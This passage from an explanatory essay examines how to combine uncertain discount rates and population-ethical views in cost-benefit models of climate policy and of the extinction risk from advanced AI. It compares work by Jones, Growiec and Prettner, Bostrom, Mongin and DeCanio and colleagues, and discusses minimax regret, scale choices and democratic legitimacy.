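Here N is the population and u(c) is each person's well-being at the new level of consumption. Since N/δ multiplies everything, it doesn't affect the best T. A planner with Stern's δ of 0.1% makes the same choice as one with a δ of 1.5%, and so does a planner who averages the two. Counting only the living makes no difference either, because their remaining years would replace 1/δ.

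The choice depends instead on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 in the United States, based on roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. The planner should run the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by h, which is 10 if h is 1%. In that case, if η is 1, the ratio rises slowly, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of 4%. If h is 2%, the target is 5, which is below the current ratio, so the planner never starts the AI.

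Critical-level views don't cancel out of this model, because a critical level makes extinction less bad but leaves the benefit of extra consumption unchanged. If nearly everyone affected is a future person and the critical level is half of today's average well-being, the ratio starts at 3 instead of 6. With η = 1 and h = 1%, the planner then runs the AI for 70 years and accepts a 50% risk.

### Longer lives

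Discounting does matter in the paper's second model, where growth takes time and AI may also reduce deaths from disease and ageing. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that a planner with an η of 2 would accept if AI made consumption infinite immediately. The last row combines the two discount rates with equal credence.

| | AI leaves the death rate at 1% a year | AI halves the death rate |
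|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Less discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, combined | 4.0% | 89% |

When η is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a modest risk of extinction. A more patient planner gives the future more weight and therefore accepts less risk if AI brings no medical benefits. If AI does bring them, the same patience leads the planner to accept a nine-in-ten risk of extinction.

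This happens because the model discounts total well-being at δ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. With a lower δ, halving the death rate cuts this net rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable. A planner would therefore give up the certainty of the old future for a one-in-eleven chance of the new one.

Much of this value comes from extra people. The birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so the population grows faster forever. Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on a constant birth rate, and gives another example where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. With no discounting, a planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction. But that example also adds people, because the population doubles. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population stayed constant, longer lives would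 add no value in themselves on the total view.

Jones notes that the model also assumes the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider the first much worse, and it is much worse on the total view if the survivors in the second case could rebuild.

### Running several discount rates

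Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without advanced AI, growing at 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions and growth reaches between 5% and 40%. They calculate results for discount rates of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%, and say that they leave out uncertainty about the rate. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept for growth of 30%. The last column is calculated from their results, with equal credence in each of the four rates.

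| η | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 69.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

In both rows, the combined limit is much closer to the most patient planner's limit than the simple average is (59% in the first row and 0.21% in the second). The dictatorship of the patient therefore appears here too. It raises the acceptable risk when η is 1 and lowers it when η is 1.5, so it doesn't always favour caution.

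With an η of 1, well-being keeps rising as people get richer, so for a patient planner the gain from faster growth never stops increasing. With an η of 1.5, well-being has a ceiling that ordinary growth would approach anyway. AI only gets people close to it sooner, which matters little to a patient planner compared with the whole future. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures mostly show the opposite when η is above 1.

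If AI is certain to cause extinction but only after a delay, a more patient planner always requires a longer delay before accepting it. With an η of 1.5 and growth of 30%, a planner who discounts at 5% would accept AI if humanity survived for at least another 118 years. The minimum rises to 196 years at a discount rate of 3% and to 3,567 years at 0.2%.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a discount rate of 3% and an η of 1.5, which gives the limit of 0.28%. This is far below the limits that Jones found, mainly because of the value they place on being alive, not the discount rate or the population view. Their well-being function reaches zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's ratio with their other settings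 would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Averaging discount rates while leaving this ratio fixed would therefore miss the more important input.

The models allow for different population views by multiplying average well-being at each date by N^ν, where N is the population. When ν is 1, the planner counts total well-being at each date, as on the total view, and when ν is 0, the planner counts average well-being. Values in between are compromises. If the population grows at a constant rate n whatever the planner decides, ν only changes the discount rate, from ρ to ρ − νn. With population growth of 1%, a planner who counts total well-being and discounts at 3% behaves like one who counts average well-being and discounts at 2%.

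This makes it easy to mix the two views, but no value of ν gives the person-affecting view, on which it is no loss if people not yet born never exist. At every value, the planner loses all well-being after extinction, including that of future people.

### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

In an earlier paper, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the discount rate from the risk of death instead of choosing it. Suppose each person has a yearly chance m of dying, humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct, and nobody has any other reason to discount. A selfish person multiplies well-being one year ahead by

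(1 − M)(1 − m)

Someone who cares about their whole family line, with a birth rate of b, uses

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and only M remains, because new people make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The population is then constant, so a planner who adds up well-being and one who averages it at each date both discount at rate M.

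The paradox in the title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should care less about the future, and so invest less in preventing extinction. This argument holds for some kinds of prevention. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, so removing a separate one-off risk of 1% is worth 10 years of present well-being. With a background risk of 1% a year, removing the same one-off risk is worth only one year. But the argument doesn't apply to measures that reduce the background risk. Halving that risk doubles the expected future however high the risk was, and Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe will work.

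Averaging is better justified here than for ethical opinions. If a planner thinks M is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% for ever, the chance of surviving to any date is the average of the two survival probabilities. The expected future is then 550 years, whereas a constant risk of 0.55%, the average of the two rates, would give 182. Only some of the survey answers for δ include extinction risk, so a modeller can't tell how much of the averaging this argument supports.

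### Safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people would pay for safety if they cared only about themselves. A common US figure for the value of a statistical life is $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. The main case assumes that AI carries a 1% extinction risk and that spending a year's output would lower it to 0.75%.

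Since nobody knows how well safety spending works, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove, the effectiveness of the spending, the value of life and the number of years until the danger passes. Jones kept the weight on future generations at zero. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

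In a second set of runs, people also cared about a future population the same size as today's. Average spending rose to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%. Raising the maximum initial risk from 2% to 10%, with no concern for future generations, had a similar effect, with average spending of 20.7%.

These two moral views are simple to combine because the model adds the welfare of future generations to that of the living. A planner with a credence of 0.5 that future generations count would give their welfare half weight, and average spending would be between 8.1% and 18.4%. Both views favour substantial spending, so the choice between them affects how much to spend but usually not whether to spend. A total view with a million-year future would give later people far more weight than the second set of runs does.

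### A person-affecting model

The two views can lead to opposite decisions about whether to build advanced AI at all. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept an extinction risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the case for existing people in detail. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

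(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The limit is 97%. If AI raised the remaining lifespan only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's later models, the risk falls as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The table shows the best delay when the initial extinction risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Three of the figures come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the 9.2-year figure follows from the same formula.

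| | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Life after AI is as good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting delays the launch in the first row and brings it forward in the second. If AI only lengthens life, most of its benefit lies centuries away, so an impatient person cares more about surviving the next few decades. If AI also makes life much better, an impatient person wants that improvement sooner.

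For a planner who considers the two discount rates in the second row equally likely to be right, averaging the values gives a wait of 9.2 years. The midpoint of the two separate answers is about eight years. The average gives a longer wait because a successful launch is worth 43 times as much without discounting as it is at 3%, so the discounted view has almost no influence.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left for later work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future generations. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected. One wrote that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Existing people can care about future generations, so a view that counts only existing people needn't be indifferent to extinction. Bostrom replied that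 he wouldn't endorse this person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view "or a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He thought it worth analysing one element at a time.

That defends the paper as one input, but the parliament still needs the other delegates' valuations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom published this half of the analysis and postponed the other half to a future that may never come. He also points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Adding the total view would answer the first complaint but not the one about consent, since a sum of life-years doesn't show who agreed to the risk.

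### Launch now or wait ten years?

The following illustration adds the half that Bostrom's model leaves out. Humanity can launch superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of extinction, or in ten years, with a 5% risk. The 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If humanity survives, it lasts a million years at the same population, and every year of life is equally good.

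On the person-affecting view, launching now gives each person an expected 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years. If they wait ten years for more research, one person in 40 dies each year, so only 78% are still alive at the launch. Each person can expect 8.8 years of life during the wait, plus 0.95 × 0.78 × 1,400, or about 1,036 years, afterwards. The total is 1,045 years, so launching now is better by 215 years per person. Even if the research removed the risk completely, launching now would be better by 161 years.

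The total view counts the whole future. Launching now gives an expected 900,000 years of human life per person alive today, and waiting gives 950,000. Waiting is better by 50,000 years per person, or 400 trillion years in all.

If a year of a living person's life counts equally on both views, a planner with a credence of c in the total view should wait when

50,000c > 215(1 − c)

This is true for any credence above about 0.43%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

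| Change | Person-affecting gain from launching now (years) | Total-view gain from waiting (years) | Credence in the total view needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 50,000 | 0.43% |
| Humanity lasts 10,000 years | 215 | 500 | 30% |
| Waiting cuts the risk only to 9% | 259 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| AI extends remaining life only to 60 years | 0.8 | 50,000 | 0.002% |
| Both views discount at 1% | 13 | 5.5 | 70% |

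A 1% discount rate has the largest effect. It shrinks the total view's stake by a factor of about 9,000 but the person-affecting stake by a factor of only 16, because most of the total view's stake lies thousands of years away. As in Greaves and Ord's extinction case, a small credence in the total view is enough only if the planner hardly discounts later well-being.

In the same case, the forum objection changes the person-affecting answer only if existing people care enough about humanity's survival. Waiting raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but each person loses 215 years of life. Each person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 4,300 years of their own life, or about three of the long lives that AI is supposed to bring.

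If the planner instead rescales the two views so that they have equal stakes in this choice, the planner waits only if their credence in the total view is above 50%, no matter how long humanity lasts.

Disagreement about δ alone can also change the decision, but only if AI makes life better. When life after AI is no better than before, the total view favours waiting at every discount rate. The population is fixed, so longer lives add no extra years in total, and AI brings only risk. At a rate of 1%, the future is worth 90 years of present well-being if humanity launches now and 95.5 if it waits. The discounted total view favours launching now only if life after AI is more than about 2.4 times as good.

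Suppose it is three times as good. With a δ of 1%, launching now is slightly better, at 270.0 years of present well-being against 267.4 for waiting. With a δ of zero, waiting is better by about 150,000 years. A planner who averages the two with equal credence should wait, and should do so even with a credence of only 0.002% in the zero rate. If the planner instead gives the whole future the same value under both rates, the credence needed rises to about 15%, so equal credence still favours waiting. Several ways of setting the scale lead to the same decision here, unlike in the choice between the two population views.

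The result also depends on which options are compared. If humanity could last a million years without superintelligence, never launching it would be the best option on the total view in the original case. On the person-affecting view, never launching is by far the worst option, with 40 years per person. When a year of a living person's life counts equally on both views, the planner should launch now if their credence in the total view is below 0.43%, wait ten years if it is between 0.43% and 2%, and never launch if it is higher. If both views are instead rescaled to the same range over all three options, waiting is best when that credence is between 26% and 62%.

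The preference for never launching disappears if AI makes life twice as good, because a 95% chance of the better future is then worth almost twice as much, on the total view, as the certainty of the present one. The credence at which waiting becomes better than launching immediately hardly changes, rising from 0.43% to 0.44%. So whether a planner with a 5% credence in the total view should delay superintelligence for ten years or forever depends on how good life is forecast to be after AI.

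## Does combining values settle a disagreement or hide it?

If a planner averages the total view and a person-affecting view to decide when to launch superintelligence, people who hold those views will disagree as much as before. Supporters of averaging offer it as a fair way to act while the disagreement continues.

### Reasons to combine

Governments have to set policy before anyone settles the value of δ, and Heal and Millner doubt that more debate would settle it. Their method weights each δ by the share of the population that holds it, so everyone's opinion counts and nobody can accuse the modeller of imposing a private ethic. They also hope it would free researchers to work on questions that evidence can answer, such as how much damage a warmer climate will do.

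Using a single discount rate has become more common. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, reviewed 515 studies that estimate the social cost of carbon. Around 60% of the studies from the 2000s reported results for several discount rates, but more than half of those published between 2015 and 2025 used only one. A 2025 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* criticizes researchers for often avoiding the ethical questions by presenting their choice of rate as a scientific finding. An openly calculated average is better than a single unexplained rate because it reveals the author's assumptions, but any other method that reveals them is also better.

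Officials may also be unsure themselves. One who thinks that δ might be zero or 1.5% has the same reason to hedge as Susan, the doctor with one vial and two dying patients.

Someone still has to supply the values to be combined. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *Climate Economics and Normative Expertise*, argues that philosophical argument can't determine a non-critical value on a numerical range. Impartiality may be a reason to set δ at exactly zero, for example, but it is hard to imagine an argument that η should be 1.3 rather than 1.4. Mintz-Woo also thinks social preferences are insufficient because the question is normative. Mintz-Woo's thesis, *Moral Uncertainty Over Policy Evaluation*, concludes that domain experts are better placed to answer it than moral philosophers or the public.

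This is a stronger argument against relying on philosophers and opinion polls than for relying on economists. If no argument favours 1.3 over 1.4, economists don't have one either, and Nesje and colleagues doubt that economists have any special expertise on ethics between generations. But economists do know what each number implies, and can warn someone who favours an η of 2 how much waste they would have to accept in transfers from rich to poor.

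### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

The same mathematics can describe a group that disagrees or one person who is undecided. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) models a planner who acts for people with different attitudes to risk and notes that the model also fits one person who is unsure of their own attitude.

Averaging moral views needs a different justification when people disagree than when one person is uncertain. Susan can endorse splitting the drug because she takes both of her moral theories seriously. If two doctors shared the vial instead, one certain that only humans count and the other certain that chimpanzees count equally, neither would have any doubt to hedge against. They might still split the drug, since each considers that almost as good as their favourite option, but this would be a bargain, and either could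 reasonably ask for something in return.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, point out that a planner who wants to serve the public but doesn't know its values faces an ordinary factual uncertainty. They accept that this reasoning doesn't cover a public whose members have clear and sharply opposed values. It might then be more accurate to treat policy as a political contest than as one planner's choice.

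Kenneth Arrow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that normative and empirical uncertainty "require different approaches". Greaves objects that they gave no argument for this and proposed no particular alternative for normative uncertainty. The objection is fair, although Arrow and colleagues could have argued that later events test forecasts but not values, and that moral theories, unlike forecasts, lack a common scale. Neither difference shows that averaging values is wrong, but together they mean that the weights and the scale are value judgements, which no later evidence can correct.

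The scale can matter more than the weights. Changing it alone moved the combined 100-year rate for views at 1% and 7% from 1.7% to 6.3%. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* mentions a related problem, Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gets so much utility from resources that a planner who maximizes total utility gives it everything. A moral theory with a large enough scale can dominate an average in the same way. Supporters of combining can rightly reply that using a single view is also a value judgement, because it gives that view all the weight. But readers can easily see that choice, while few will notice a choice of scale.

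Some views get no weight because they don't fit into the model. Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that this measure can accommodate many ethical theories. They suggest that a modeller could approximate a right by attaching an enormous cost to violating it. But if justice forbids any individual to emit more than a certain amount, no single carbon price can represent that limit, because the wrongness of a ton depends on who emits it. Similarly, no value of δ or credence in the total view can express Haggstrom's demand that most people should agree before anyone gambles with human survival.

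### Agreement for opposite reasons

People sometimes support the same policy for reasons that contradict each other. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. In Mongin's example, an international organization offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes this. The other group treasures the old way of life and supports the bridge because it expects it to bring only a little extra trade.

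| | Chance that the old way of life disappears | Value if it does | Value if it doesn't | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | +10 | 0 | +8.0 |
| Second group | 10% | −20 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Average of the inputs | 45% | −5 | +2.5 | −0.9 |

Both groups want the bridge. A planner who averages their forecasts and their values separately would reject it, but a planner who averages their final valuations would approve it. If everyone learned that the old way of life was certain to disappear, the second group would oppose the bridge. Mongin concludes that the groups' agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

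The example is related to an impossibility theorem. Suppose people differ in both beliefs and values, and a planner maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference. Under some technical conditions, the planner must then adopt one person's beliefs or one person's values outright. The theorem no longer applies if the planner follows unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the underlying probabilities and values.

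Mongin shows that even unanimous probabilities can mislead. Suppose an urn contains 90% black balls and 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the other person must also have drawn one for the total to be even. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both balls were white, so the true answer is 100%. Averaging experts' probabilities without asking for their reasons can lose evidence in this way.

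*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) proves a more recent theorem about a planner who suspects that everybody's beliefs are somewhat wrong. The paper opens with experts who disagree about AI, some of whom expect medical advances while others fear mass unemployment or human extinction. The planner may adopt any mixture of the experts' beliefs, and respects unanimous preferences about outcomes that everyone values in the same way. Mudekereza proves that this planner always adopts one individual's beliefs rather than a mixture. The intuition is that a mixture of two models has less evidence behind it than either model. If one expert's theory implies a 1% risk of extinction and another's implies 50%, an equal mixture gives 25.5%, which neither theory supports.

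Mixing becomes possible again if people's values differ and the sets of beliefs they consider plausible overlap in a particular way. The planner then gives more weight to people who consider a narrower set of beliefs plausible, whether or not their confidence is justified. The theorem is about beliefs, so it doesn't rule out averaging values. But a catastrophe model needs a probability of extinction as well as a δ and a population view, and combining experts' probabilities raises separate problems.

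Philosophers and economists may agree less than their shared support for a 2% discount rate suggests. *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), a news report on Nesje and colleagues' survey, describes a strong consensus, but the two groups reached similar rates from different values of δ and η. Both can accept a 2% rate for evaluating a flood barrier while growth continues, yet their median δ values imply very different estimates of the loss from extinction.

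Agreement on a decision can still carry authority. Mongin notes that voters might unanimously elect a president for conflicting or tactical reasons, and the result would be legitimate because the people had decided. A parliament that adopted a 2% discount rate would give that rate the same kind of authority, but it would not have approved the δ that a modeller later derives from the rate.

### Minimax regret

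DeCanio and colleagues argue against choosing any single discount rate. They use minimax regret, a rule that needs no credences. A policy's regret on a given view is how far it falls short of the best policy on that view. The planner chooses the policy whose highest regret across all the views is lowest.

They tried the rule in a simple model of the climate and the economy, using all 42 combinations of seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, and six climate models. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each combination, added a policy of no cuts, and tested all 43 policies against every combination. They did this for nine sets of assumptions about the cost of cuts and the damage from warming. In all nine, the rule selected a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of them, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C under all six climate models.

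The table gives some of their regret figures, in present value, for one climate model and the middle settings. The last column is a further calculation from those figures. It divides each regret by the regret from doing nothing at the same discount rate, then takes the highest result.

| Policy designed for | Regret if 1% is right | Regret if 4% is right | Regret if 7% is right | Highest regret at any rate | Highest regret relative to doing nothing |
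|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 325% |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 161% |
| 3% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 4% | 1.63 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 31% |
| 6% | 3.63 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 3.63 | 11% |
| No cuts | 41.26 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 41.26 | 100% |

The choice of 2% depends on how regret is measured. In present-value terms, doing nothing has a regret of 41 at a discount rate of 1% but only 0.09 at 7%, so the rule mostly limits regret at low rates. If the planner instead measures each view's regret as a share of its regret from doing nothing, the best policies are those designed for 5% or 6%.

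The minimax regret choice also depends on which discount rates are on the list. With this climate model, dropping the 1% rate moves the choice from 2% to 3%. DeCanio and colleagues left out a rate of zero because their model has no solution at that rate. Minimax regret doesn't weight views by how many people hold them or how likely they are to be right, so whoever draws up the list has a great deal of influence over the result.

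In the superintelligence example, where humanity could launch now, wait ten years or never launch, the rule selects never launching. If a year of a living person's life counts equally on both population views, the highest regret is 100,000 years per person for launching now, 50,000 for waiting and 1,220 for never launching. A planner who was 99.9% sure of the person-affecting view would get the same answer from the rule, but would launch now if they averaged by credence instead.

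DeCanio and colleagues recommend the rule partly as a way to build consensus, because people can look up how each policy performs by their own values. The table of regrets provides that benefit by itself, and a government could publish it without adopting the rule.

### Separate results and break-even credences

A modeller who reports results separately for each view needs no weights and no common scale. Fleurbaey and colleagues cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the social cost of carbon for 2015, which ran from $11 to $105 a ton, with a central value of $36. The agency varied both the discount rate and the size of the climate impacts, so the range doesn't show how much of the gap came from values. A study cited by Guerriero and colleagues shows the effect of the discount rate more clearly, with an average of $80 at a rate of 3% and $308 at 1.5%.

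Fleurbaey and colleagues divide the calculation into four steps. A modeller first projects how an extra ton of carbon dioxide changes the climate, then works out the physical consequences, puts a money value on them and converts future money into present money. Only the last two steps require ethical judgements. A modeller could therefore publish the physical consequences once and let readers apply different values, but would have to rerun the model for each set of values if it also calculates the best policy.

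Beck (2017) interviewed climate-economy modelers for *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary* and found that they knew some of their choices were partly ethical. Beck concludes that no model can be free of values and recommends stating value-laden assumptions openly and presenting results as conditional on them.

Separate results can leave a minister with contradictory advice and no idea how to choose. A break-even credence helps by showing how confident someone must be in one view for the advice to change. Suppose that view A favours a project by an amount a, and view B opposes it by b on the same scale. A planner with a credence of c in view A should approve the project when ca is greater than (1 − c)b, which means when

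c > b / (a + b)

Take the government that could spend £10 today to prevent £100 of damage in 100 years. If consumption won't grow, the discount rate is simply δ. With a δ of 1%, the project's benefits exceed its cost by £26.79 in today's money. With a δ of 5%, they fall short by £9.33. The break-even credence in the 1% view is therefore 26% if well-being today has the same value on both views, but scaling the views differently would change that threshold.

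| What the two views value equally | Credence in the 1% view needed to approve the project |
|---|---|
| Well-being today | 26% |
| The whole future | 64% |
| Well-being in year 100 | 95% |

Readers can now use their own credences. On all three scales, a reader with a credence of 0.2 in the 1% view should reject the project, and one with 0.97 should approve it. For a reader with 0.5, the decision depends on the scale, and a modeller who reported only the first threshold would have hidden this.

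With more than two views, there is no single threshold. If we add a view with a δ of 3%, on which the project falls £5.02 short, the break-even credence in the 1% view lies between 16% and 26% on the present-day scale, depending on how the reader divides the remaining credence. The threshold also doesn't reflect the size of the stakes, since doubling every cost and benefit leaves it unchanged. A useful report would also include the gain or loss on each view.

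Ministers could choose a credence that produces the answer they already want. They can do the same with a range of discount rates, but opponents can more easily challenge a stated credence.

### Voting and deliberation

Guerriero and colleagues think scientific consensus can't settle these ethical judgements, and call for ethical inquiry and political deliberation. A parliament could vote on δ or directly on policies. The two votes can give conflicting results, as they did for the three voters at 1%, 4% and 7%.

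A vote needs no common scale, but it ignores how much each voter thinks is at stake. It also settles only what to do. If δ has a correct value, a majority can be wrong about it, and if it doesn't, a later majority can reverse the decision without having learned anything new. Deliberation might do more, because people have to give reasons. It could reveal, for example, that two groups support a policy for opposite reasons, before the result disappoints one of them.

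Guerriero and colleagues report the philosopher John Broome's worry that a low discount rate may be ethically right but politically self-defeating, because the present generation makes the decisions and won't accept large sacrifices for people in the distant future.

### Three questions to ask of a combined parameter

A reader who sees only a combined value cannot recover what each view recommends. In Jones's model of an AI that halves the death rate, combining two discount rates gave a highest acceptable extinction risk of 89%, which hides the fact that one of the rates gives a limit of 30%. A value today of 18.4p for a pound in 100 years could come from two people who favour discount rates of 1% and 7%, or from a profession that agrees on 1.7%. Publishing the separate values next to the combined one solves the problem and takes little extra space. With gamma discounting, a reader who knows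 the mean and standard deviation can reconstruct the spread of rates, but not the mixture of forecasts and ethical judgements behind them.

*Does the advice depend on the scale?* The 89% limit falls to 61% if values are rescaled so that a successful outcome has the same total value at both discount rates. When AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the same rescaling moves the combined limit only from 4.0% to 5.1%. A planner facing a 6% extinction risk would refuse it on either scale, although a planner using only one of the two discount rates would accept up to 7.1%. In that case, combining the rates gives someone who is unsure between them a usable answer. The choice between launching superintelligence now and waiting ten years was far more sensitive to the scale.

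*Who was entitled to set the weights?* Heal and Millner would count everyone in the population equally, but somebody still has to decide whether the population is a country or the whole world. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) similarly asks whether planners who know their citizens' attitudes to uncertainty have the moral authority and political legitimacy to override them. The paper considers it at least questionable for planners to impose their own attitude on a whole society.

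Nordhaus and Weitzman made this kind of complaint about Stern, accusing him of replacing the preferences people reveal in markets with his own ethics. Greaves sets out four replies. When people discount their own later well-being, they aren't judging how much other people's should count. Governments need not respect irrational discounting, even when it affects only people now alive. People also dispute whether a democratic government acts only for present voters or is partly a trustee for later generations. Finally, a document like Stern's review is meant to contribute to democratic debate, not to report its outcome.

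The last reply also weakens Heal and Millner's case for combining. A modeller who publishes results for one clearly labelled view makes an argument that others can answer, and so imposes nothing on anyone. The question of entitlement becomes pressing when an official body adopts a number that civil servants apply to every project, as with the British Treasury's discount rate. An average adopted this way needs the same political authorization as any other official rate, and including many opinions doesn't provide it.

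Greaves illustrates the dispute about trusteeship with two economists. Stephen Marglin took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, while Arthur Pigou thought it had a clear duty to protect the unborn as well. A survey of citizens could in principle supply all the weights on Marglin's view, but on Pigou's, someone must also represent unborn people, who can't be surveyed. When the decision is about extinction, the government is also deciding whether those people will ever exist.
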